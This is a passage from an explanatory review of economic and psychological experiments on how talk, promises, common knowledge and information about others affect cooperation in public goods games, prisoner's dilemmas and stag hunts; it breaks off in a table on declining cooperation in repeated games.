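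In the full model, the effect of talk depends on how far the players' interests conflict. Jin and colleagues measured this with the K index, which is the amount a player gains if everyone cooperates instead of defecting, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs she could receive. In the four-player token game, she gains 12 tokens when everyone cooperates, and her payoff can be anywhere from 8 to 44, so K is a third. In the dollar game of 1977 it is about a quarter. When K was higher, people cooperated more and talk helped less. The estimated effect of talk fell by about 0.07 for every rise of 0.1 in K.

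Jin and colleagues compared 267 cooperation rates from threshold games with 1,219 from games without a threshold. Cooperation was higher overall in the threshold games, but talk made a bigger difference in the games without one. Theory might suggest that talk would matter more in threshold games, since a selfish player may have a reason to keep a promise there but not in a linear game. Perhaps people need less persuading when they can already see that contributing may be in their interest. The comparison is between experiments, not within them, so researchers who study threshold games may also differ from the rest in unrecorded ways.

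Cooperation was clearly higher when players could answer each other than when messages went only one way. Jin and colleagues found no clear difference in cooperation between one-way messages and no messages, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

Talk explained about 3.6 per cent of the variation in cooperation rates, rewards and punishments 3.4 per cent, and the severity of the conflict 1.8 per cent. All the features in the main model together explained about 12.5 per cent. Talk was therefore among the researchers' best predictors of cooperation, but it is too weak to predict how a particular group will behave.

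Another weakness of comparing studies is that they differ in ways other than whether players could talk. In this collection, experiments with talk were somewhat older, more often used psychology rather than economics students, and more often offered players only a choice between cooperating fully and not at all. Jin and colleagues adjusted for all of these differences but could not adjust for any that went unrecorded. They also ran more than ten meta-analyses of experiments that had varied a feature of the game directly, and the results largely agreed with their main findings.

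### Missing and small studies

A meta-analysis can also overstate the effect of talk if researchers publish the experiments in which talk worked and leave the others unpublished. Of the cooperation rates that Jin and colleagues used, 94 per cent came from published work. They checked whether small studies reported unusual rates, as they would if journals had selected studies for their results, and found only a slight relationship with sample size. But they tested the level of cooperation, not the difference between the levels with and without talk. If a researcher finds 50 per cent cooperation with talk and 48 without, and never publishes the result, the average level in the literature hardly changes, but the average effect of talk becomes too large.

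Publication bias is worse when experiments are small. If an experiment compares ten groups that talk with ten that don't, the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if d is at least about 0.94. If the true value were 0.5 and journals accepted only significant results, every published experiment of that size would report an effect at least about 1.9 times the true one. This doesn't show that the experiments on talk were selected in this way, and selection alone can't easily explain an effect as large as the one in 1977. But the average of 1.01 is more likely to be too high than too low.

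Counting people can also make an experiment seem more precise than it is. Eight people who discuss a dilemma together influence each other, so their choices are not independent evidence. If one persuasive speaker wins over the whole group, all eight choices reflect that speaker's influence. Dawes and colleagues therefore treated each group in their Eugene experiment as one observation, which reduced 143 people to 20 data points.

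### Varying fourteen features at once

Alsobay and colleagues argue that earlier experiments can't settle which features of a game matter most, because each varied one or two and kept the rest at values the researcher happened to choose. A meta-analysis doesn't solve this, since the experiments it combines also differ in their procedures and participants. The team therefore ran all the games themselves, drawing combinations of features almost at random from the whole range and counting every result, whether or not it was significant. Groups had 2 to 20 players, games lasted 1 to 30 rounds, and some games had a chat window.

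They mainly studied punishment. They ran the games in pairs that were identical except that players in one game could pay to fine each other. The first wave ran 320 conditions once each, and the second ran 40 new conditions 8 to 12 times each to check whether the patterns held. The effect of fines varied greatly between games. In the second wave, fines lowered rescaled efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

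Alsobay and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict how well a group would do with fines, given the features of the game and how well a similar group had done without them. The model accounted for about half of the variation in the second wave. They asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions, and none did better than the model. On average, the academics' predictions were hardly more accurate than assuming every game would turn out like the average one.

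To find out how much each feature mattered, they shuffled its values among the games of the second wave, so that the model received the wrong value for many of them, and measured how much its prediction error rose. Shuffling chat raised the error by 60 per cent. Shuffling whether players' money started in their own account or in the common fund raised it by 18 per cent. Whether players could give any amount or only all or nothing came third, and the number of rounds came fourth, at 11.5 per cent. The size of a fine relative to what it cost the player who imposed it made almost no difference.

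The figure of 60 per cent measures how much chat matters to the success of punishment, not how much chat affects cooperation. If chat led players to contribute nearly everything in games without fines, and adding fines changed nothing, the model could predict the result with fines from the result without them. Wrong information about chat would then barely affect its predictions, so chat could rank low even though it had raised contributions enormously. Chat could also rank high if it did nothing by itself but stopped players from wasting money on fines. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups consistently benefited more from being able to punish when they could chat.

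Longer games made fines more worthwhile only if players could talk, and less so if they could see one another's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that groups who talk may set a norm early and then rarely need to enforce it, which would leave more rounds in which to benefit, but their experiment does not test that explanation. It does bear on the choice that Ostrom and colleagues set up between covenants and swords, since players who could fine one another but not talk often ended up poorer for doing so.

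The players talked only by typing, so meeting in person can't explain why chat mattered in this experiment. Much of the evidence behind Balliet's average comes from people talking face to face. Alsobay and colleagues treated chat as a single feature that was either on or off, and they note that later experiments could break it down by what people say and who can say it to whom.

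## Experiments that separate the reasons why talk works

Researchers have offered several explanations for the effect of talk. People may understand the game better after discussing it. They may come to feel that they belong to one group and care more about what the others earn. They may agree on what each of them ought to do, or make promises they dislike breaking. Talk may also help them judge who will cooperate, which is useful to conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do.

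The explanations have different implications for parties who deal with each other mainly through documents, because a letter can convey a promise but not a tone of voice. An ordinary conversation about a dilemma may work in all of these ways at once, so experimenters have had to change the conversation, or what follows it, to tell them apart.

### Understanding the game, or caring about the group

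Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, ran a one-round public goods game with 216 people in twelve villages in northern Namibia. Each player in a group of four had 10 coins. The experimenters doubled the coins put into a common fund and split the total equally, so each coin contributed returned half a coin to every member. Players chose anonymously and earned, on average, more than a day's local wage.

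| What the group did before choosing | Average contribution, out of 10 coins |
| --- | --- |
| Did not talk | 3.31 |
| Talked about agriculture, before hearing about the game | 4.14 |
| Heard the rules, then discussed the game | 5.46 |

Each player also answered two questions about the rules. About 90 per cent of those who had discussed the game got both right, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others, so talk improved understanding. But in all three conditions, players who got an answer wrong gave more than players who got both right. If talk had only cleared up confusion, it would probably have lowered contributions.

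Understanding can still help when it means seeing how much everyone gains from cooperating. *The Group Discussion Effect* (Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp, 2013) describes an experiment by Hopthrow and Abrams (2010), who asked people what they would do in a prisoner's dilemma, then formed groups of only cooperators or only defectors. After discussion, the groups of cooperators were more likely to decide to cooperate. The difference disappeared when the payoffs made the advantage of mutual cooperation easy to demonstrate, so talk could then persuade even a group of defectors.

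The villagers who talked about agriculture did not yet know about the game, so they could not have made promises about it or explained it to each other. Their extra 0.83 coins, 39 per cent of the gain from discussing the game itself, would have to come from feeling closer to the people in their group. This evidence is only suggestive, because a simple comparison with the silent groups was not statistically significant. Both kinds of talk helped most when players had few friends or relatives in their group, and neither had a significant effect in groups made up entirely of friends and family. Hoenow and Pourviseh infer that talk and existing relationships are substitutes.

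Other experiments suggest that group feeling alone does not explain why talk increases cooperation. *Encouraging cooperation* (Mulford, Jackson and Svedsäter, 2008) reports that sorting people into categories had a fairly weak effect on cooperation, though unrelated tasks that required coordination did increase it. Bouas and Komorita (1996) used a shared fate to bind groups together, then had some discuss the dilemma and others discuss something else. According to Meleady and colleagues, both sets reported equally strong group feeling, but those that discussed the dilemma cooperated more.

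Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas*, separated group feeling from promises more neatly. If talk works by making people care about their group, it should raise contributions most when a contribution does the group a lot of good, but if people are keeping their word, its usefulness should matter much less. They varied both talk and usefulness among 441 female undergraduates and found that talk had about the same effect however useful a contribution was. Even when contributing made little difference to whether the group obtained its benefit, cooperation was 30 per cent higher after discussion. The result counts against group feeling as the main explanation, though an agreement about what is fair could produce it as well as a promise.

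### Why people keep promises

In *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation*, Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988) let players keep a sum of money or give it up for the other members of their group. After a group had discussed the choice, the experimenter announced that any money they gave up would go to a different group. Even so, 59 per cent gave it up, compared with 30 per cent of people who had not talked.

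Meleady and colleagues take this as a sign that people honour an agreement whoever benefits from it. Orbell and colleagues gave more weight to group identity as the direct cause of cooperation. The surprise does not settle the question, because a friendly conversation could make people feel generous for a while, even towards the other group.

An experiment by Braver and Wilson (1986) is harder to explain without promises. Three members of a nine-person group had to give up their money for the bonus to be paid, and only the members who kept theirs received it. Each group decided to pick the three by lottery. Although the choices were anonymous, 71 per cent of the people picked gave up their money.

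People might keep promises because they fear exposure, as some of the players in Dawes's 1977 groups seemed to. Kerr and colleagues tested this in 1997 by telling groups that their discussions would be videotaped. They later told some groups that the recorder had failed, showed them a ruined cassette, and promised that nobody would find out who had given what. They told the other groups that everyone's decision would become known. Cooperation was equally high in both conditions, which suggests that people kept their promises more out of conscience than concern for their reputation.

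Conscience could work in two ways. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) proposed that people feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. In its game, one player decided whether to trust another, who could then act in both their interests or take more for herself. Written messages from the second player made the first more likely to trust her, and made her more likely to act in both their interests. Promises also raised expectations, and players who believed more was expected of them were more likely to act in both players' interests.

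But a promise both raises the other person's expectations and commits the speaker. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated these effects by switching partners. After pairs had exchanged messages, he gave some of the deciding players a new partner and showed them what someone else had promised that partner. The new partners did not know about the switch, so their expectations did not change. If people only wanted to avoid disappointing others, they should have treated the new partner as well as the old one. Instead, they were more willing to keep their own promises than someone else's.

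Ismayilov and Potters (2014) raised another possibility, that promises reveal who is trustworthy without making anyone more so. In their trust game, people tended to keep their written promises even when these never reached the other player. Yet people who had exchanged only irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy. These results are a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between people who promise and people who don't. But that possibility does not explain Vanberg's result, because he chose at random which players changed partners.

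The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri puts more weight on what people expect of each other. In *Covenants without Swords* (2002), she argues that talk activates social norms, particularly the norm of keeping promises, and that group identity does not explain the evidence. If such norms worked by making people expect more cooperation from others, talk should have raised the Namibian villagers' expectations. Before choosing, each villager guessed the others' average contribution and received a reward for a correct answer. Talk raised contributions by about two coins but hardly changed the average guess. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that people felt bound by their own standards even if they did not fully believe the others. This is an inference, since nobody recorded the conversations and only 54 per cent of those who had discussed the game said they had coordinated their decisions.

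### Splitting a gain of 56 points

In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tried to measure how much of the effect of talk comes from promises and how much from recognising what type of person the other player is. Participants in Amsterdam played a single prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each earned 8 euros if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the other nothing, so defecting paid 4 euros more whatever the other player did.

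| What the pair did | Share who cooperated | Average stated chance that the partner would cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose, then met in silence for ten seconds | 21 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Met in silence for ten seconds, then chose | 24 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Talked for two minutes without promises, then chose | 43 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Talked freely for two minutes, then chose | 77 per cent | 70 per cent |

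Even the players in the first row knew that they would have to face their partner afterwards. Bohnet and Frey (1999) had found that people cooperate more if they have seen each other, but players in that study's anonymous condition never met. He and colleagues think that the players who did meet cooperated more because they worried about their reputation. In their own experiment, where that worry was present in all conditions, seeing the partner first made no clear difference.

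In the third row, players could say anything except a statement that their later choice could turn into a lie. They could not promise to cooperate, but they could discuss fairness or themselves. Some participants tried to commit themselves anyway. Eight pairs who were supposed to be silent used signs, and three pairs swapped identity cards. The reported figures exclude these pairs, along with 13 pairs who admitted making forbidden promises and a few others. Including them raises the second figure from 24 to 33 per cent and barely changes the rest.

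Subtracting each row from the next divides the 56-point gain into 3 points from seeing the partner, 19 from talk without promises, and 34, or about 60 per cent, from promises. But a promise also tells the listener what to expect, and a conditional cooperator who hears one may cooperate for that reason. He and colleagues wanted to count only the effect on the person who makes the promise as commitment, so they used the players' beliefs to separate it from the effect on the listener.

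They took everyone in the first three rows, where nobody could make a promise, and calculated how often people with each level of confidence in their partner cooperated. The rate rose from almost nobody among the most pessimistic to almost everyone among the most optimistic. They then used these rates to predict how many of the players who had talked freely would cooperate, given each player's confidence. If only confidence had changed, 62.4 per cent of these players would have cooperated, but about 77 per cent did. The extra 14.6 points are the effect of commitment and make up 26 per cent of the gain. He and colleagues attributed the other 74 per cent to recognising the partner's type.

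The 74 per cent is a remainder, so it includes anything that made players more confident, whether or not they could tell a cooperator from a defector. A player who believed every promise would add to it. The two shares also depend on each other. Players presumably believed promises because they expected people to feel bound by them, so if people stopped feeling bound, much of the confidence would disappear too.

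Players who met before choosing stated their final beliefs after they had chosen, and were not paid for accuracy, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to justify their choices. He and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that beliefs also tracked the partner's actual choice, which self-justification would not explain. The villagers in Namibia stated their expectations before choosing and were paid for accuracy, and their expectations did not rise. They also mostly knew each other already, while the participants in Amsterdam were mostly strangers with more to learn about each other. Either this or the difference in how beliefs were measured could account for the conflicting results.

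The abstract of the published version, *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (Management Science, 2017), attributes the largest part of the increase to "type detection" and calls commitment an important factor, but gives neither percentage. The ranking is therefore better supported than the 74 per cent figure, which comes from the working paper.

After talking freely, players rated partners who went on to cooperate as 37 percentage points more likely to do so, on average, than partners who went on to defect. The difference was 16 points without promises and close to zero in the silent conditions. Players may have told cooperators from defectors largely by listening for promises. Of the 61 players who made one, 54 cooperated, while only 3 of the other 13 did. A listener who trusted everyone who promised and nobody else would have been right about 64 of the 74 players. Other cues may have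 helped a little, since players were somewhat more confident in partners who would cooperate even after allowing for promises, though the estimate is imprecise. Studies of television game shows, where the sums are much larger, found no link between partners' choices after free discussion.

Dawes's players in 1977 could not use promises in this way because the experimenters required everyone to make one. In Amsterdam, people could avoid the subject, and most of those who avoided it defected. A promise is much more informative when the speaker could easily have said nothing.

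### Face to face, on video, in chat and in bare numbers

Balliet's average effect was much larger for face-to-face talk than for written messages, but individual experiments support different explanations. In a four-player public goods game by Brosig, Weimann and Ockenfels (2003), talk raised cooperation only if players could see each other while communicating. This experiment and one by Jensen and colleagues (2000) together covered media from written messages to meetings in person. Hoenow and Pourviseh conclude from them that cooperation rises with the richness of the medium. Yet the anonymous chat room mentioned earlier, tested by Bochet, Page and Putterman (2006), was almost as effective as a meeting in person. Seeing each other may therefore help, but free conversation without it can sometimes work nearly as well.

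Studies agree more about the effect of announcing numbers alone. Bochet and colleagues also let some players announce only how much they intended to give, as did Chen and Komorita (1994). According to Hoenow and Pourviseh, neither found that this raised contributions above the level without communication. In Wilson and Sell's 1997 experiment, players who could communicate only by sending their intended contributions through a computer gave less than a group that could not communicate at all.

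Exchanging numbers can fail to help a group even when a selfish player has some reason to tell the truth. Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How Cheap Talk Enhances Efficiency in Threshold Public Goods Games*, put people in groups of three that needed two contributors to produce the public good. Each player knew only her own cost of contributing, so the group gained by finding out who could contribute most cheaply. Some groups exchanged yes-or-no messages, some exchanged numbers, and some chatted freely by text, but only free chat clearly raised efficiency.

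Ready-made messages seem to have a similar weakness. In a 2010 experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg, cited by He and colleagues, restricted messages worked much less well than free ones. In Cason and Mui (2015), which they also cite, players had to join forces against a leader who was exploiting one of them. Messages that stated only an intended choice were not enough, while free messages let players explain their motives.

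A player who intends to free-ride can send the number 20 as easily as anyone else. Deception is harder in a conversation, where others can ask her what she will do if somebody gives less, or notice that she never quite answers. Some players still deceive others in free talk. In Amsterdam, 7 of the 61 players who promised to cooperate defected, and all 7 came from the group that a separate test had classed as selfish. But 84 per cent of the selfish players who made promises kept them, more than the theory of selfish players would predict.

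Repeated false pledges can do more damage than silence if players learn to ignore what everyone says. But players need to see what a person did to know that their pledge was false. If they learn only the group's total contribution, they may blame the wrong person or nobody.

### Which effects survive in writing

People can keep promises without having seen each other's faces. Players in the experiments of Charness and Dufwenberg and of Ismayilov and Potters sent written messages. To agree on what each party should do, people need to be able to object and propose something else, but the chat experiments suggest that they can do this by typing. Explaining the payoffs should be at least as easy in writing. People need a meeting or a good video link to read each other's voices and expressions. Meeting probably also helps strangers feel close, although Kurzban (2001) found that even unrelated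 messages sent by computer raised cooperation.

Formal statements are a less promising form of writing, because officials usually draft them in advance and readers cannot question them. If every company or government in a group signs the same text because refusing would look bad, the signatures are as poor a guide to who will comply as the promises that Dawes's experimenters demanded in 1977. Signatures are more informative when some parties decline to sign.

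In Vanberg's experiment with switched partners, players felt bound mainly by their own promises and were less willing to act on someone else's. A new chief executive or minister who inherits a predecessor's written pledge is in much the same position.

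## Experiments that change what players know about payoffs and about each other

People who talk about a dilemma learn about each other, but they may also make promises and start to like each other. Some experimenters have therefore changed what players know without letting them talk. They told players how much the others stood to gain, what the others had been told, or how cooperative the others were. A player may need all of this information, because she may know that everyone would gain from a full fund but doubt that the others have noticed, or be sure they have noticed but suspect they are free-riders.

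### What the others stand to gain

In the four-player game, everyone knows what the common fund is worth to the others. Outside the laboratory, people often value a common good differently and can only guess what it is worth to others. *The Effect of Incomplete Information in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment* (Marks and Croson, 1999) compared players who knew exactly what the good was worth to the others with players who had only limited information. It found no significant difference in how often groups reached the threshold or in how much they gave. Rondeau et al. (1999) gave students in large groups different values for the good in a similar game, and their result also held regardless of what the students knew. Deutchman cites Marks and Croson among studies showing that uncertainty tends to reduce cooperation, but Marks and Croson reported no such effect.

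One possible reason is that telling people about each other's payoffs can help some groups and harm others. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and must give 40 in total to obtain a good worth 25 tokens to Anna and 13 to each of the others. If they don't know each other's values, each may assume that the others value the good equally and so give 10. The group succeeds, and Anna gains 15 while the others gain 3 each. If the experimenter announces the values, the other three may think it fairer for everyone to gain 6, which would require Anna to give 19 and the others 7 each. If they give 7 but Anna still gives 10, the total is 31 and the group fails.

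Suppose the good is worth 37 tokens to Anna and 9 to each of the others. The other three would lose by giving 10, so an equal split cannot work. If Anna does not know their values, she cannot tell that the group will probably fail unless she gives more than 13. If everyone knows the values, they can see that all four would gain if Anna gave 19 and the others gave 7 each.

Research on coordination games suggests that conflicts over fairness are common. *Compromise or Alternation?*, a 2026 experiment on unequal payoffs, cites earlier findings that players tend to prefer fairer outcomes to more efficient ones and that even small differences in payoffs can make them less confident of settling on the same outcome. In Marks and Croson's experiment, the good and bad effects of information may have cancelled out, or players may have paid little attention to what the others stood to gain. Their result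 was not statistically significant, so it can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out a modest effect.

Players may also be unsure what the good is worth to anyone, themselves included. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* studied a game in which each player had some private evidence about its value and could send the others a message. If the others believe her, a player always does best to report good news, because this encourages them to contribute without putting her own money at risk. Even so, messages were largely truthful and had a substantial effect on contributions. Many players seemed to contribute when at least two of three pieces of information were favourable. A company that warns its rivals about a danger has a similar reason to exaggerate, since it gains if they slow down and it doesn't. Its rivals may be right to discount the warning, but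 the experiment suggests that they should not ignore it.

### What the others have been told

Thomas et al. (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, studied a version of the stag hunt. Participants played online as a butcher or a baker. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with the partner, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together could pay more, but only if both chose it. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, the researchers ran four experiments with 1,033 people.

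The researchers varied what players knew about the higher profit. Some knew about it but not whether their partner did. Others learned from a messenger that their partner knew too, and some of these also learned that their partner knew that they knew. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the higher profit to both players. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) quotes rounded results from the lead author, Kyle Thomas. Peters et al. (2019) repeated part of the work of Thomas et al., and the table shows both sets of figures.

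| What the player knew | Tried to work together, Thomas's summary | Tried to work together, 2019 replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The higher profit | About 15 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Also that the partner knew | About 50 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Also that the partner knew that she knew | About 50 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Everything, from a public announcement | About 85 per cent | 70 per cent |

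The replication found the same order but a much smaller difference between the top and bottom rows, with a d of about 0.7 compared with about 1.9 in Thomas's summary (using the usual conversion for yes-or-no choices). It kept 247 participants after excluding 345, so its percentages are fairly uncertain too.

Even the smaller difference could change what a sensible player should do. Suppose working alone pays 5 dollars, and working together pays 8 dollars if the partner joins in and nothing otherwise. Trying to work together is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 62.5 per cent likely to join in. At the rates in the replication, the partner would be that likely to join in only after a public announcement.

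People seem to recognise common knowledge mainly by noticing that an event was public. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants read about two neighbours who both know about a car crash. When the neighbours had seen it together, participants were on average 88 per cent confident that the neighbours knew about it, and still 73 per cent confident about beliefs with six layers, in which one neighbour knows that the other knows, and so on. Hardly anyone can follow six layers, so participants probably inferred these beliefs from the neighbours having seen the crash together.

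Participants also made mistakes. In another version, Sally's roommate told her about the crash and that Edward had seen it, but Edward had no idea that Sally knew. Participants still judged beliefs of any depth to be justified 23 per cent of the time. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 people, who tried to coordinate on the basis of only a few layers of shared knowledge even when failing to coordinate carried a heavy penalty. Officials who read the same confidential report separately might make a similar mistake.

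### Common knowledge of a threshold

*Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to groups. Participants played online in groups of six. Each had 30 cents and could give all of it or nothing. If the number of contributors reached a threshold, the experimenters doubled the contributions and split them equally. Otherwise, the contributors lost their money. In the common-knowledge condition, participants read that everyone had seen the same instructions and knew that the others had too. In the private-knowledge condition, each participant read that no one else knew the threshold for certain. The table gives the percentage who contributed with private knowledge, then with common knowledge.

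| Contributors needed | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threshold | 50 | 66 | Not tested |
| Two of six | 70, then 78 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Four of six | 72, then 72 | 72, then 78 | 77, then 82 |
| All six | 65, then 78 | 76, then 81 | 79, then 85 |
| All thresholds together | 69, then 76 | 74, then 80 | 78, then 83 |

Common knowledge raised contributions by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment, a d of about 0.2, compared with Balliet's average of 1.01 for communication. In the first experiment, introducing a threshold had a larger effect than making it common knowledge. Contributions rose from 50 to 69 per cent even when players' knowledge of the threshold was private.

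Deutchman suggests several reasons for the small effect. A few lines of text on a screen may establish common knowledge less well than eye contact, the stakes were small, and contributions were already high, which left little room to rise.

The comparison also differs from the one in the stag hunt. Participants with private knowledge could not be sure that the others knew the threshold, and Deutchman and colleagues did not include a condition with shared knowledge. The result therefore does not separate the effect of everyone knowing the threshold from the effect of everyone knowing that everyone knows it.

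The proposed explanation for the effect is that common knowledge makes people more certain about what the others will do. In the second experiment, participants predicted how many of the other five would contribute, with a 10-cent bonus for a correct answer, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With common knowledge, they expected more contributors and were about 9 points more confident. Once the analysis accounted for either measure, common knowledge had no detectable effect of its own. The third experiment gave similar results.

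This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured the predictions instead of assigning them at random. People who like to contribute may also expect others to contribute. The link between predictions and contributions could therefore partly reflect personality, and the analysis may overstate the effect of certainty.

This research is cited with two different sample sizes. In the preprint, *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game*, Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2021) reported two experiments with 4,111 participants. The 2022 journal article added a third experiment with 1,469 participants, for a total of 5,580. Deutchman describes all three in his 2023 dissertation, although its abstract for the research still refers to "two preregistered studies".

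### Does common knowledge help in a true dilemma?

Greater confidence that others will cooperate gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate in a stag hunt but not in a social dilemma. Whether a threshold turns the dilemma into a coordination problem depends on its level, although Deutchman and colleagues treat it as doing so. The table shows how many cents a player in their game would earn by giving and by keeping.

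| How many of the other five give | Two needed: give, keep | Four needed: give, keep | Six needed: give, keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0, 30 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| One | 20, 30 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| Two | 30, 50 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| Three | 40, 60 | 40, 30 | 0, 30 |
| Four | 50, 70 | 50, 70 | 0, 30 |
| Five | 60, 80 | 60, 80 | 60, 30 |

When the group needs all six members to give, the game is a stag hunt. When it needs four, giving pays only if exactly three others give. When it needs two, the game is a true social dilemma by Dawes's definition, because keeping always pays more, even though everyone earns 60 cents if all give and only 30 if all keep.

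Common knowledge raised contributions from 70 to 78 per cent in this version, a statistically significant difference. This may be the best evidence that common knowledge can help in a true dilemma, but it is thin. Only one of the three experiments tested this threshold. When the group needed four contributors, common knowledge made no difference in that same experiment, though it did in the second experiment. The researchers concluded that the apparent differences between thresholds might be spurious.

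Participants may not have worked out the payoffs either. A threshold of two contributors gives nobody a selfish reason to contribute, and it adds the risk that a lone contributor loses everything. Yet 70 per cent contributed with private knowledge of the threshold, compared with 50 per cent when there was no threshold. Perhaps people took the threshold as a sign of how many people ought to contribute, or assumed that it made contributing worthwhile.

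Common knowledge can also reduce cooperation. In a volunteer's dilemma, the group needs only one person to act, and each would prefer somebody else to do it. Suppose acting costs 1 dollar, and everyone loses 4 dollars if nobody acts. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person acts with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. This probability is 75 per cent with two people and about 29 per cent with five, and the chance that nobody acts rises from about 6 to 18 per cent. Behavioral Scientist explains the bystander effect this way, as rational behaviour by people who all know that the others know somebody needs help.

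Someone who thinks only she has noticed an emergency can't rely on anyone else to help. In *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), an experiment based on this idea, participants showed the classic bystander effect when they had common knowledge that help was needed. Deutchman notes that this is in tension with his own result, because members of a group that needs four contributors out of six also have a reason to leave the work to others. He suggests that common knowledge might reduce cooperation where people's interests conflict, and says researchers still need to test this in the prisoner's dilemma.

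Another experiment, *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* (Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues, 2019), comes close to a dilemma. Players could ask others for help when they were in need. A player who helps gives something up at the time, but helping may also be in her own interest if she can expect help in return later. The result in the title therefore doesn't show that common knowledge leads people to cooperate when they have no selfish reason to.

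### Whether the others are cooperators

Information about the other players can help in a true dilemma if enough players are conditional cooperators. In a 2001 experiment by Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr, about 30 per cent of participants were pure free-riders. The others were willing to contribute to some extent, mostly if others did too, according to *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020). At that rate, only about a quarter of randomly formed groups of four would contain no free-rider. Telling people the truth about a typical group could therefore discourage them from contributing.

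Gächter and Christian Thöni avoided this in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People* (2005) by grouping participants who had contributed similar amounts in an earlier game and telling them they had been grouped this way. Groups of cooperators then maintained higher contributions than even the most cooperative randomly formed groups.

Sorting changes who is in a group as well as what its members know. If a third of participants are strong cooperators, only one in 27 random groups of three consists entirely of them, so even the best random groups probably contained some less cooperative people. The experiment shows what happens when cooperators are grouped together and know it, but not how much of the gain came from that knowledge.

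Gächter and Thöni also grouped free-riders together, expecting them to contribute nothing. These groups cooperated a good deal at first, then stopped. The theory assumes that selfish players know the others are selfish too, but these players had learned only that the others gave little once, so some may have hoped that giving early would encourage the rest.

Ananish Chaudhuri and Tirnud Paichayontvijit tested the effect of information more directly in *Conditional Cooperation and Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* (2006) by telling participants that their group included conditional cooperators. Contributions rose, especially among participants who were themselves conditional cooperators, as one would expect if the information made them less afraid of being the only one to give.

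This result is better evidence than the one with two contributors out of six, because the game had no threshold that might have confused people about their own interests. But participants may have taken the announcement as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to contribute. They also had good reason to believe the announcement, since the experimenters gained nothing from their contributions. Rivals would find such a claim harder to trust if one of them made it about itself.

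*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead large language models to cooperate, mostly in tests using the prisoner's dilemma. In the dollar version described earlier, suppose a player believes there is a probability s that her partner will make the same choice she does. She expects 3s dollars from cooperating and 5 − 4s from defecting, so cooperating looks better if s is above five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent. Many game theorists reject this reasoning because her choice does not cause her partner's. The reasoning is more plausible for two copies of the same model that receive the same input, since they may well produce the same answer.

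## Repeated games and the decline of cooperation

Players who hear that their group contains cooperators tend to give more. But when players in a repeated game cannot talk or fine each other, even a group that starts well usually gives less over time. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West combined results from 237 linear public goods games with 17,940 participants. On average, players gave 49 per cent of their tokens in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, players would give about 27 per cent in the tenth round.

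Opening contributions agree with Ledyard's survey, but final contributions vary more. In Isaac and Walker's rounds without communication, contributions approached zero, while according to *The stability of conditional cooperation*, cooperation in repeated dilemmas rarely disappears completely. Burton-Chellew and West excluded every game in which players could talk to, fine or reward one another, so their figures are a good baseline for judging what communication adds.

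### What makes contributions fall faster or slower

Contributions fell faster when groups were smaller and when the return per token was lower. The return seems to matter less at the start. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, people who decided only once did not give significantly more when the return was higher.

The rate of decline also depends on the number of rounds. Contributions that start at 49 per cent and fall by 2.4 points each round would reach zero by about round 21, so the fall must be slower in long games. In a 1994 experiment, Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams found that contributions fell more slowly when people played 40 or 60 rounds than when they played ten.

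Contributions are sometimes higher. They averaged 73 per cent among players without fines in the games that Alsobay and colleagues ran, though some of those groups could chat and some started with their money already in the common fund.

### Giving slightly less than the others

One explanation for the decline is that most people are conditional cooperators, but not perfect ones. Fischbacher and Gächter tested this in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (2010), using the four-player game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Each participant stated how much she would give for every average amount the others might give. Participants also played ten rounds with changing partners and said what they expected the others to contribute. Many were willing to give more if the others did, but typically a little less than the others gave. When they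 saw how little the others gave, they lowered their expectations, and then gave less than they expected the others to give.

Suppose each conditional cooperator gives 10 tokens in the first round and, in each later round, gives a fixed share of the group's average contribution in the previous round. The table shows the average contribution in three kinds of group.

| Round | Four players who match 80 per cent | Three who match fully, one free-rider | Three who match 80 per cent, one free-rider |
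| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
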